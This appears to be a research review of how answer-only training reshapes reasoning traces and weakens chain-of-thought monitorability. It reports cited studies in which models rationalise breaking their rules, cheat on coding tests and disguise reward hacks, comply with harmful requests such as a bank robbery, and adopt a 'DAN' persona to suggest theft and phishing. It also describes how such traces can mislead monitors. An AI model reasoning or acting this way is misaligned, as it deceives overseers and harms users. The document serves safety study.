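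Instruction-following data may therefore both help and hinder monitoring. It raised Xiong and colleagues' monitorability score, perhaps by making models more attentive to their prompts, which could also help them obey a request to leave something out of their traces. Xiong and colleagues didn't measure controllability, so this second effect is a conjecture. OpenAI also acknowledges that controllability is only an indirect measure of risk. Being able to write in lowercase on request doesn't necessarily mean that a model can hide a plan, or that it has a reason to.

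### Why the wording changes

Strange wording may be useful shorthand. If a compressed phrase helps a model keep track of its working, or lets it finish before a length limit, training will reinforce it. Sullivan and Koller cite Jose's *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* (2025), which found that removing the illegible parts of traces considerably reduced performance. That suggests the model was using the text, though performance may also have fallen because cutting any part of a trace leaves the model with an unfamiliar input. Rewriting the same content in plain English would be a better test. If accuracy fell, the odd wording itself would probably be helping.

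Pressure to be brief doesn't always make traces harder to monitor. When Xiong and colleagues raised the length limit during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, accuracy improved slightly but average monitorability fell from 0.36 to 0.29. They suggest the longer limit encouraged diffuse, repetitive reasoning.

Neutral drift can change a model's wording by chance, even if the new wording has no benefit. The Llama and Gemma runs fit this account, since chance should take each run in a different direction. But useful shorthand could produce the same pattern, because many different codes would work equally well. Developers should be able to correct neutral drift with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas banning a useful shorthand should reduce accuracy somewhat.

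Sharpening is the most natural explanation for Xiong and colleagues' early gains. As a model settles on fewer ways of reasoning, a monitor has fewer patterns to deal with, and once the output is narrow, there is less to gain from narrowing it further. Qwen's runs also fit this explanation, since models that strengthen the same existing habits should stay readable to one another. But entropy tends to fall throughout this kind of training, so anything that improves during training will correlate with that fall. Sharpening can also work against disclosure, because if the most successful existing habit is to use a hint without mentioning it, training will make that habit more common.

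Wording can also come from the training data. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B learned to reason from traces that DeepSeek-R1 generated, so some of its phrases may have originated in DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning. Inherited wording should be present before the new training starts, and models with the same teacher should share it. Sullivan and Koller used base models partly to avoid such contamination, so inheritance is a poor explanation for their results. Inheritance is much harder to rule out in commercial models, where shorthand that emerged in one model could reach its successors through generated data.

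Tomek Korbak said in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that models already used some words idiosyncratically but that it was unclear how much this hindered monitoring. More recently, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model's traces contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the UK's AI Security Institute that many properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

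These declines can't be attributed to answer-only rewards alone, because newer models also differ in pretraining, architecture and generated data. To isolate the effect, a developer would have to compare checkpoints from immediately before and after reinforcement learning, ideally over several runs. The developer would then have to check whether the model still reached the same answers when given plain-English rewrites of the later traces.

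## Reasoning that argues for the rewarded answer

Training only on answers can change the content of a model's reasoning while leaving its language plain. The model can learn to argue for whichever answer the reward favoured, even when its instructions ask for a different one. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, call this motivated reasoning. They take the term from psychology, where it means reasoning towards an outcome one already wants by stressing the reasons for it and playing down the reasons against it.

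People tend to trust an intelligence test that rates them highly and mistrust one that doesn't, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Our inner "lawyer" often manipulates our ethical decision-making*. Similarly, an AI agent in *Trilemma* (2026) recognised that a statement was false, kept reasoning, and concluded "it's not a lie".

### Motive, error and post-hoc text

Suppose the instructions tell a model to prefer guaranteed payments to gambles, and the choice is between a guaranteed £50 and a coin toss that pays £120 or nothing. A model making an honest error might misread the toss as also guaranteeing £50. A model reasoning post hoc might choose the £50 before writing anything, then write "the instructions favour the guaranteed payment", which is true. A model engaged in motivated reasoning might write that the toss is worth £60 on average, that real security comes from having more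 money, and that the instructions therefore favour the toss.

Motivated reasoning can reach a true conclusion, as LaBossiere (2026) points out in *Motivated Reasoning*, so checking whether the answer is wrong isn't enough to identify it. A better sign is that the model argues for the opposite answer when researchers reward that one instead, because an honest error is a poor explanation for the switch.

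Motivated reasoning can be post hoc, but it can also determine the answer, since a model might talk itself into an answer it would otherwise have refused to give. Howe and Carroll also distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithfulness. A trace can accurately reflect the model's computation and still mislead a reader if that computation was biased towards one conclusion.

### Five tasks with the instructions reversed

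Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on five tasks. One used HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and rewarded the model for complying. The other four used two sets of everyday choices, one between a safe and a risky option and the other between a smaller immediate payoff and a larger delayed one. At test time, they added a "constitution" to the prompt, a list of principles that opposed the behavior rewarded in training. Each of the four choice tasks is named after the behavior described in its constitution, so the model was trained to do the opposite of what the name suggests.

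| Task | Training rewarded | Test instructions favoured |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Complying with harmful requests | Weighing the user's intent and the risks |
| Risky | The safe option | The risky option |
| Safe | The risky option | The safe option |
| Now | The delayed payoff | The immediate payoff |
| Later | The immediate payoff | The delayed payoff |

For each training prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, each with a trace and an answer. On HarmBench, another copy of Llama scored how fully the model complied, from 1 to 10. On the choice tasks, the score was 1 for recommending the rewarded option and 0 otherwise. A penalty for badly formatted output taught the model to use the reasoning and answer tags, but no reward depended on the content of the trace. The researchers then trained the model towards its highest-scoring response and away from its lowest-scoring one, and repeated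 the process for ten rounds.

In one HarmBench example, a user asks how to rob a bank at gunpoint and get away with it. Before training, the model refused, writing that it couldn't provide instructions for a crime. After four rounds, it complied in full, starting with a step called "Plan and Reconnaissance". The reasoning became more strained as compliance grew. In one trace, the model justified writing a racist essay by arguing that the essay would make people angry, and that their anger would raise awareness and help fight racism.

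Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the traces from the constitution tests from 1 (fully genuine reasoning) to 5 (fully motivated reasoning). Motivated reasoning increased over training on all five tasks. One of the researchers also rated 50 traces from a late round of one task and came within a point of Gemini's rating on 46 of them. Motivated reasoning increased both in a model that argued for safe options against instructions to take risks and in one that argued for risky options against instructions to be safe, which a single misunderstanding of the questions would not produce.

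These arguments can also mislead a monitor into approving a violation that it would have caught if it had read only the answer.

How much motivated reasoning increases depends partly on the test prompt. On the four choice tasks, the prompt asked the model first which answer it thought was correct, then to work through the constitution. This order may encourage the model to defend its first choice. Howe and Carroll reply that the model writes everything in one pass and already has the constitution in its prompt when it gives its first view. When they used a stricter prompt that simply told the models to follow the constitution, the models obeyed more often. Motivated reasoning still usually increased over training, but less smoothly. They ran each experiment once, on about 60 test prompts per task.

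### Rules that the model learned in training

In those tests the rule was in the prompt, but in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained it into the model's weights. They trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution that included avoiding serious harm. Then they used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems and penalise it for answering the same requests in their original form. The reward did not depend on the reasoning trace in either stage of reinforcement learning.

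When the original gpt-oss-20b went through the same second stage, its rate of harmful answers on the rewritten test requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The model with the constitution had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps it was about as harmful as the original. The two models differed mainly in their reasoning. For the model with the constitution, 92% of harmful answers followed reasoning that its rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The figure for the original model was only 34%, and its reasoning often treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem.

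Some of this gap probably comes from the earlier training. To teach the model the constitution, Khursheed and colleagues fine-tuned it on traces with reasoning about the rules before the answer. This may have taught the model to discuss the rules, which it must do to argue them away, and the later reward may have changed only the conclusions it reached.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports a similar result after reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Four models learned to use prohibited shortcuts, and their reasoning often disguised this. One model correctly identified the shortcuts as reward hacks but described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking.

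A dubious argument can result from unclear instructions rather than a motive. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave coding agents a specification and a test that contradicted it. Five of seven models cheated to satisfy the test, in 88% of episodes overall, and some justified this by calling the tests "the source of truth". When the researchers added one sentence stating which had priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes. The models may have misread an ambiguous task, but a model inclined towards passing the tests might also have stopped because it could no longer justify cheating. Khursheed and colleagues reminded their models of the constitution, and the rate of harmful answers still didn't return close to its original level, so uncertainty about the rule is a less convincing explanation for their result.

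### Learning the habit from a teacher

A model can also acquire the habit by imitation. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, used two teachers. One was the ordinary Qwen3.5-9B, and the other was a version of it that earlier training had taught to favour gambles and sometimes rationalise them. Each teacher answered three sets of questions:

- dilemmas where the model could choose either option
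- dilemmas where a rule required the guaranteed option
- a mixture of 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with that rule

Koghuashvili fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-9B on each of the six resulting datasets, training it on the teacher's reasoning as well as its final answers. Students of the motivated reasoner learned to rationalise breaking a rule, and could learn this even when their training data contained no rule to break. The habit also transferred to Gemma 4 12B and to a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

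This experiment shows that students can inherit motivated reasoning from a teacher's traces. It is not evidence that training on answers alone shapes reasoning, because the students were trained directly on the traces. The result still matters for developers who leave traces unscored during reinforcement learning, because their model may already have learned such reasoning from a teacher.

Removing the worst examples might not help much. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied other traits a model had picked up in fine-tuning, including confusion about dates and a tendency to blackmail in an artificial test scenario. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed these two traits, but deleting the prompts did not.

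### How an answer reward could favour arguments

The usual explanation is that rewarding an answer also reinforces the reasoning that led to it, which here would favour arguments for the rewarded answer. Baum (2026) uses an incentive analysis in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* to argue that reward can favour motivated reasoning even when it doesn't directly evaluate the reasoning.

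Suppose a rule forbids the rewarded answer. Before training, the model states the rule plainly in half of its traces and then gives the rewarded answer 20% of the time. In the other half, it argues that the rule doesn't apply and gives the rewarded answer 90% of the time. At the KL-penalised optimum with β = 0.5, the share of traces with the argument rises from 50% to 75%. The model also breaks the rule more often after stating it plainly, giving the rewarded answer in 65% of those traces, up from 20%.

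Among the rewarded answers, though, the share that follow an argument is 82% both before and after training, because the optimum multiplies the probability of every rewarded response by the same factor. The model doesn't have to invent new excuses, because the ones that already tended to come before violations become common along with the violations.

This could explain much of what Howe and Carroll saw, since fully genuine reasoning declined about as fast as obedience to the constitution did. It might also help explain the gap between 92% and 34%. A model trained strongly against causing harm may seldom give a harmful answer without first finding an excuse, so most of the harmful answers that training could reinforce would come with excuses.

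Rewarding an answer doesn't always make the reasoning argue for it. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice maths problems whose correct answer was always option A, then shuffled the options. Many of the smaller models kept choosing A, but some still worked out the correct number first. On 66% of test problems, Qwen2.5-3B made the wrong final choice although its reasoning supported the right answer, as judged by a language model. The figure was 19% under a stricter check that compared only the last number in the trace with the right answer.

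The likely reason is that correct reasoning always led to option A during training, so an honest calculation never lowered the model's reward and training did not select against it. It is also harder to argue for a wrong number than for a generous reading of a principle.

### A learned preference as the alternative

Training may instead have taught the model only a preference, which it then reasons from openly. In Howe and Carroll's four choice tasks, the constitution appeared only at test time, so training could not have selected for traces that misread it. A training trace that argued for waiting because the delayed payoff was larger could have been entirely reasonable. HarmBench is different because Llama's safety training had already discouraged the rewarded answers, so the model had something to argue against from the start.

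A model reasoning openly from a preference might write, "The instructions favour the delayed payoff, but I would take the money now." A monitor could easily flag that as a violation. In one of Howe and Carroll's examples, the model took the immediate payoff but claimed that the constitution's principle of helpfulness supported the choice, and it played down the larger payoff with the remark "I may not even need it in a year". The model may really have preferred the immediate payoff, but it did not acknowledge that this conflicted with the instructions. The two explanations could be combined, since some of Koghuashvili's students learned from dilemmas without a rule and began to rationalise only when they were given a rule.

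One experiment that could help separate the explanations is to take a checkpoint from early in training, replace its arguments with plain statements of the conflict, and measure how often it still gives the rewarded answer. Selection can explain the arguments only if they make that answer more likely, in which case replacing them should make it less frequent. The checkpoint must be early because a fully trained model may break the rule regardless of what it has written.

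Counting traces only among violations would also help. A rise in open violations as a share of these traces over training would favour the preference account. If arguments became a larger share, training would be doing more than making existing violations common.

To test whether the model has misunderstood its instructions, one could ask it what they require without asking it to choose an option. If it states the rule correctly then, but misstates it when the rule counts against the option it favors, misunderstanding alone doesn't explain the error.

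In *Catching rationalization in the act*, probes run before the model began reasoning predicted motivated reasoning as accurately as a language model that read the whole trace. This suggests that the inclination toward an answer often comes before the argument for it. But in that study the inclination came from hints in the prompt. Even a preference that now comes before the trace could have formed because training reinforced earlier arguments.

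The most direct test would be to keep the same reward but update the model only on its answer tokens, so that training never reinforced an argument. If the model still learned to argue for the rewarded answer, training on the answers must have changed its reasoning through the weights that produce both.

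## How training on responses reaches the reasoning through shared weights

A training step on answer tokens changes weights that the model also uses to write its reasoning traces. How much the traces change along with the answers depends on how similarly the network processes the two parts of the text.

### One step on an answer token

Suppose an update acts on a single answer token y. Plain gradient training changes the weights θ by

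Δθ = η · A · ∇log π(y)

where η is the step size and A is the advantage. In supervised fine-tuning A is 1, because every target token should become more likely. A small change in the weights changes any quantity by roughly the inner product of that quantity's own gradient with the change. For the log-probability of a trace token c, this gives

Δlog π(c) ≈ η · A · ⟨∇log π(c), ∇log π(y)⟩

The inner product is positive if the weight changes that make y more likely also make c more likely. It is near zero if the two tokens depend on different weights, and negative if raising the probability of one lowers that of the other. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) derives the same kind of approximation for how training on one example affects another, with an error that shrinks with the square of the step size. A real update sums these terms over all the answer tokens in a batch, so a weak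 similarity that always has the same sign can matter more than a strong one whose sign varies.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) splits the effect into three factors. The first is how the loss pushes the network's scores at the trained token. The second, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly the shared weights carry that push to scores elsewhere. The third is how the changes in those scores change the probabilities. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that, for a small step, training on one example changes a second about as much as training on the second would change the first.

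Spillover changes the probability of any trace token whose gradient resembles those of the trained answer tokens, including tokens with no effect on the answer and tokens that the model needs. Selection through the answer, by contrast, changes a trace token's probability on average only if the token changes the model's chance of success.

Suppose the phrase "I'm not sure" appears in half of a model's answers and half of its traces, and the developer penalises it in answers but doesn't score the traces. The logit for writing the phrase, which the logistic function turns into a probability, is s + a in answers and s + t in traces, where s is shared and all three numbers start at zero. A training step that lowers s and a by 1 each leaves t unchanged, because t has no effect on answers. The logit falls to −2 in answers and −1 in traces, so the phrase's frequency falls from 50% to 12% in answers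 and to 27% in traces.

The formula above predicts 30% for the traces. Each log-probability has a gradient of 0.5 with respect to each of its two numbers, so the inner product is 0.25. The step corresponds to η = 2 and A = −1, so it multiplies the trace probability by e^(−0.5). The remaining error arises because a unit step isn't small.

With less sharing, the traces change less. If the logits were s + 3a and s + 3t, training that cut the phrase to 12% of answers would leave it in 45% of traces. The change in frequency also depends on how common the phrase was before training. In the original example, a phrase that opened 99.9% of traces would still open 99.7% of them after the same unit step, so the frequency of a nearly universal habit can barely change even when its logit shifts substantially.

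These calculations assume plain gradient descent. Most developers use optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight, so the inner product is only a guide to what their updates do. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) lists further complications in applying the theory to language models, including the enormous number of possible responses and the fact that each token depends on those before it.

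### Keeping selection out

In reinforcement learning, selection through the answer and spillover can simultaneously change how often the phrase appears in traces. Their relative size probably depends on the task. When a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and then a single number, nearly all of the update comes from the trace. In chat training, answers are long, so spillover can come from more tokens.

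Fine-tuning on questions and answers with an empty reasoning block between them isolates spillover, because there are no traces to select among. If the model reasons differently once the developer turns reasoning back on, the change came through the weights. This works only if the developer excludes the empty block from the loss, since otherwise the model is trained directly to leave it empty.

*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) compared such choices by fine-tuning four small reasoning models on chemistry questions whose target answers included explanations but no reasoning traces. A trace counted as valid if it was complete, non-empty and separable from the answer. In Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, valid traces on new chemistry questions fell to 0%, whether the training text contained an empty reasoning block or left out the reasoning markers. Accuracy rose to between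 50% and 57%, so someone checking only the answers would have seen an improvement.

When Twist and colleagues excluded the empty block from the loss, those two models kept many more of their traces. But the other two models still showed some damage when the loss covered only the final response. Llama-R1-8B produced valid traces for 54% of the chemistry questions. Olmo-3-7B produced them for 53% of a set of school maths problems, and most of its failures were traces that began but never properly ended. The loss in these runs didn't cover the reasoning block, so training on the answers must have affected it through the shared weights.

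Masking doesn't reliably protect valid traces either. On the maths problems, Olmo kept 80% of its valid traces when the empty block counted in the loss, more than it kept with masking. Losing some traces also doesn't necessarily make the remaining ones worse. After standard fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B wrote a valid trace for only 60% of the maths problems, but it answered 98% of those correctly.

The same problem has appeared in other models trained for specific jobs. In *OraclePhys* (2026), a model fine-tuned to give direct answers to questions about structures could no longer use its thinking mode. Every attempt hit the token limit without closing the reasoning block. The researchers fixed this with 4,000 short generated chains of reasoning, after which the traces ended within about 170 tokens. In *GRADE* (2026), which evaluated AI tutors, switching thinking on after fine-tuning produced an empty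 chain, and one score fell from 0.72 to 0.22. Training on empty reasoning blocks could explain an empty chain. The endless traces in *OraclePhys* look more like spillover, because a model that had only learned to leave the block empty would close it at once.

### New actions in the old style

All of these cases concern whether a trace appears and ends properly. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) also studied how training on responses affected traces that still worked. They wanted to teach small reasoning models to act as agents by imitating stronger models, some of which hide their reasoning. For each turn, the student's training text contained the task and history so far, an empty reasoning block and the teacher's action, such as a piece of code. Only the action counted in the loss. The researchers then tested the students with reasoning switched on.

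The students had learned the new behaviour. On AppWorld, where an agent operates everyday apps through code, training on the actions of Qwen3.6-27B raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B from 7% to 18% and that of Qwen3-32B from 12% to 25%. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the teacher, the rates rose to 35% and 44%. On a set of software bugs, the gains with Qwen3.6-27B as the teacher were smaller, from 3% to 6% and from 6% to 14%. Kopiczko and colleagues call this cross-format transfer. It resembles emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers leads to broad bad behaviour, but here the transferred behaviour is useful.

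The students' reasoning kept its old style. Kopiczko and colleagues compared traces from the original Qwen3-4B with traces from students trained in three ways. "Action-only" is the method just described. "Full trace" also trained the student on the teacher's reasoning. "Summary" trained the student on the action and a one- or two-sentence summary of the teacher's reasoning, placed between the empty block and the action.

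| Training | Median trace, all turns | Median trace, first turn | Opens with "Okay" | Contains "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 541 tokens | 4,626–4,799 | 100% | 98% |
| Action-only | 219 | 4,502–4,740 | 100% | 90% |
| Summary | 49 | 976–2,399 | 86% | 77% |
| Full trace | 70 | 180–192 | 0% | 5% |

The first-turn figures are ranges over three runs, and the last two columns come from the first two turns in a single run.

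The full-trace student copied its teacher and opened 85% of its traces with "The user wants". The action-only student opened every trace with "Okay", as it had before training. Its typical trace shrank from 541 tokens to 219, but this may have little to do with style. The student's new actions led it into different situations, and it took more turns per task, so more of its traces came from later turns, where the original model also wrote less. The first turn is the fairest comparison because every student starts from the same prompt, and there the action-only traces were only about 3% shorter.

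### What the anchor was holding

The traces may have kept their style because another part of the training preserved it, so this result doesn't show that only behaviour spills over. About 15% of the examples in each update were the original student's own responses to maths, chat and other general prompts, and a KL penalty kept the new student close to the original on them. In the earlier example, this is like training t to rise by 1 to offset the fall in s. Traces can then keep their wording even if training on the answers pushes it to change.

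Kopiczko and colleagues also trained students without this penalty. The action-only student still improved on AppWorld, from 7% to 14%, so the new behaviour can transfer without the anchor. On held-out responses, however, it diverged from the original model about nine times as much as the anchored student did. They measured the wording of traces only in anchored runs, so their results don't show how much style would have transferred without the anchor.

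In another experiment, the anchor covered the behaviour too. Its saved responses came from the original student's attempts at AppWorld training tasks, and the action-only student ended at 7%, no better than when it started. A developer can therefore block the spillover of behaviour by holding the model in place, with reasoning on, in the same setting as the training. A developer might also protect traces while still training answers by applying the penalty only to trace tokens from the relevant tasks. Kopiczko and colleagues didn't test this, and it would fail where the new behaviour depends on new reasoning.

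The summary students give better evidence that style can spread from the trained output into the reasoning. They had the same anchor and were never trained on the text inside the reasoning block, yet their first-turn traces shrank from more than 4,600 tokens to between 976 and 2,399. One explanation is that a summary, as prose about what to do next, resembles a trace much more than code does. If the network treats the two kinds of prose similarly, the inner products between their gradients should be larger. If this explanation is right, the code-only targets in the action-only runs made style less likely to spread, and training on ordinary conversational answers could affect traces more.

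The transfer can also be specific. The summary students had learned to write a summary before every action, but they never wrote one at test time. In training, a summary always followed an empty block, and empty blocks never occurred in the tests. Their success rate still improved, and it was higher than that of the action-only students, at 35% on AppWorld for Qwen3-4B. When the researchers shuffled the summaries among unrelated turns, the rate fell to 23%, so most of the extra benefit depended on what the summaries contained.

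Text accompanying an action can greatly reduce the transfer. A teacher often writes a sentence or two alongside its action, and Kopiczko and colleagues normally removed this text from the training data. When they left it in, the success rate of action-only students taught by GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 35% to 6%, even though the actions were the same. The experiments don't explain why, so it is harder to predict how training on answers that mix prose and actions would affect reasoning.

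### Is the new behaviour visible in the trace?

If the student keeps its old wording but now reasons towards the new action, someone monitoring the traces can still predict that action. If it writes its old reasoning and then acts like the teacher anyway, the traces are less informative but look the same as before, so the monitor could be misled.

Published examples favour the first possibility, but there are very few. In one, the task is to find the most followed artist that a user follows on Spotify. The action-only student's trace leads up to listing the available functions as a first step and includes the command for doing so. The researchers didn't measure how often any student's traces matched its actions.

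They did test how much one student needed its reasoning. The Qwen3-32B summary student fixed 22% of the software bugs with reasoning on and 5% with it off, while the original model fixed 6% with it on and 4% with it off. The student's drop is a little surprising because it had trained only on examples with an empty reasoning block. The new behaviour therefore seems to work through the reasoning, at least in that student. However, the test would give the same result if the student needed its reasoning to work on the bugs but wrote nothing there about its new habits.

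The wording measures also have limits, because a word with a strong and specific role, such as "Okay", could survive while subtler habits change. *Mid-Think* (2026) found that reasoning models rely heavily on "Okay" to enter their reasoning mode. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) traces the habit to training text, where "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in one stage of Olmo-3-7B's training. Editing that text made "Chicken" work as a cue for reasoning instead.

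The action-only student shows signs of this. The share of its traces containing "Wait" fell from 98% to 90%. That is a drop of 1.7 in the logit, larger than the drop of 1 that took "I'm not sure" from 50% to 27% of traces in the toy case. Traces containing "Let me" became somewhat more common. These figures come from one run, and shorter or different tasks at the second turn could account for part of the changes, so they show only that counting a few common words can't rule out spillover into style.

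### How far the two modes move together

Hybrid reasoning models, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace, offer another way to measure spillover. In Qwen3, the prompts for the two modes differ only in the empty reasoning block that precedes the answer when thinking is off. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* shows that a small part of the network keeps the modes separate. The researchers stopped the 5% of attention heads that attend most to the empty block from attending to it. In Qwen3-8B, this moved the average activations 78% of the way from the non-thinking to the thinking mode, compared with 3% when they did the same to random heads.

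Reinforcement learning with thinking off can therefore bring back reasoning habits that the model already has. In the same experiments, training Qwen3-8B this way raised its accuracy on AIME problems from 17% to 43%, and its answers became longer and more reflective. When the researchers multiplied the weight changes by three, 51% of answers contained the marker that closes a reasoning block. The original model never wrote this marker in 1,260 responses with thinking off, and the reward didn't depend on it. This suggests that the updates affected a set of learned habits, not just the words that training had reinforced.

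*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) also found that hybrid models only partly suppress their reasoning with thinking off. These results are evidence that reasoning habits spill over into answers. Because the one-step formula is symmetric, it implies that training on answers has a matching effect on traces, but this effect may be smaller than the effect on the answers themselves. In the toy example, the step changes the answer logit by 2 and the trace logit by 1.

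In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B with thinking off, then measured its average activations at a middle layer in both modes. At two later points in training, activations with thinking off had moved by 53% and 66% of the original distance between the modes, while those with thinking on had moved by only 6% and 10%. The training used no reasoning traces, so selection among traces can't explain the movement with thinking on.

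This is the most direct sign that the traces were fairly stable, but it is an average over every token the model wrote. A trace might be thousands of tokens long and contain one sentence in which the model admits to using a hint. Losing that sentence would hardly change the average, though it could be the only thing a monitor was looking for. Maths training also gives the model no particular reason to stop writing such sentences, whereas training on tone or safety might.

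### Preference training and the missing measurements

Preference training matters most for this question because it shapes the tone of answers and what models admit in them, and developers often apply it to models whose reasoning traces they want to leave unchanged. The existing experiments mostly combine spillover with selection. In *Thinking LLMs* (2024), a judge scored only the responses, but the preferred and rejected pairs used for training also included the thoughts. Training therefore made the preferred thoughts more likely because good responses followed them.

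*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) examined how thoughts changed after reinforcement learning for chat. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to list the traits of the thoughts that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote before and after training, and to find which traits had become more or less common. After training, the thoughts showed more of the strategies that the researchers associate with good writers. In a second model, the thoughts also grew longer during training. But training reinforced the thoughts along with the answers, so selection would have favored planning that led to better answers even without spillover.

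Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, came closer to separating the two. They ranked responses by their final answers alone, then combined two preference losses, one on the trace and answer together and the other on answers written after an empty thinking block. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 started with a 16% win rate on a chat benchmark with thinking on. Their method raised it to 26%, while an ordinary preference method raised it to 18%. Training on the empty-block examples may have improved answers written after full traces, which would be another case of cross-format transfer, but Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to less noisy updates.

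The researchers report only chat scores, with thinking on and off, and one set of mathematics scores. These don't measure whether the traces became more polite, left out more doubts or mentioned fewer hints. To find out, the researchers could train a model on the empty-block loss alone, switch thinking back on and compare its traces with the original model's on the same prompts.

Comparisons between traces and answers in existing models offer only indirect evidence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that open reasoning models sometimes acknowledge a hint in the trace but not in the answer. It hypothesizes that training on outcomes teaches models to present clean answers without discouraging them from mentioning hints in their reasoning. If that is right, the habit of omitting hints has not fully carried over to the reasoning. But the traces might have mentioned hints even more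 often before training, and comparing only the finished models can't show whether they did.

It is similarly unclear whether safety training changes the reasons in a trace along with the decision to comply or refuse. According to *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), between 70% and 97% of prompts get the same safety label whether or not the model thinks first, depending on the model and the set of prompts. The two formats evidently share much of that decision, so training it in one should affect the other. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) notes that penalising content in outputs can also reduce it in traces, both because traces correlate with outputs and because the same weights produce both.

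A developer could estimate spillover before a full run by taking one small training step on a batch of answers, with the trace tokens masked, and then checking how the probabilities of sentences in saved traces have changed. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* used a similar one-step test on whole responses with thinking off. The step moved the activations slightly towards the thinking mode, and the movement reversed when the researchers shuffled the advantages within each group.

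A single training step would be most useful to study if the pattern of influence persisted through training. Earlier work by Ren and Sutherland, which *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* cites, found that one example's relative influence on others stayed roughly stable during fine-tuning. The saved sentences should include the rare ones that matter for monitoring, such as admitted doubts, planned shortcuts and remarks about what the user wants to hear.

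## Emergent misalignment in reasoning after training on answers

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad answers. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In the example answers, the assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. Models trained on secure code didn't do this.

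Emergent misalignment in reasoning models is a useful test of whether training on answers changes unscored traces. A developer can reward bad answers on one subject, then read the model's reasoning on other subjects. If that reasoning also changes, training on answers has affected reasoning on subjects the training didn't cover.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, asked their models 44 questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o rated how evil each answer was from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. If an answer was garbled, off-topic, satirical or a refusal, the researchers sampled another, so their score is the share of serious, coherent answers that were misaligned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment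 Is Alike*, compared 8 open models and 13 training sets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

Results also vary across replications. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured emergent misalignment rates of 27% to 35% in three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually avoided it.

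### Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also ran reinforcement learning on the reasoning model o3-mini, using 6,000 synthetic prompts about code, health, law and car maintenance. One grader rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice, and another rewarded the opposite. They repeated the training on a "helpful-only" o3-mini, whose earlier training had left out safety data. Both versions scored 0% for misalignment before this training.

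Models rewarded for bad answers generally became more misaligned as training continued, and the effect was much stronger in helpful-only models, which had no safety training. Models rewarded for good answers did not become more misaligned. Training failed only for the ordinary o3-mini rewarded for bad health advice, which collapsed without earning a high reward. Safety training had made no such difference when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on written examples of bad answers. They suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning, where it learns from its own output.

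A reward gives a model only a number, rather than text to imitate such as a set of 6,000 bad answers. Wang and colleagues take their result as a sign that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has an internal representation of it that training can strengthen.

Training on bad answers also changed the traces. The original o3-mini's traces often included reminders that it was answering as ChatGPT. After the training, they sometimes included another role, such as a "bad boy persona", "AntiGPT" or "DAN" ("Do Anything Now", a character that users ask chatbots to play to get around their safety rules). A separate o3-mini judge found such roles on substantially more prompts in models rewarded for bad advice than in those rewarded for good advice. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) nevertheless describes these statements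 as occasional.

In one example, a user needs money quickly and asks for ten ideas. The helpful-only model had been trained on insecure code, and nothing in that training rewarded advice about money. In its trace, the model writes several times that it will avoid anything illegal. It then cites a "transformation exception" that supposedly allows illegal suggestions, decides to portray ChatGPT as DAN and recommends theft, hacking and phishing.

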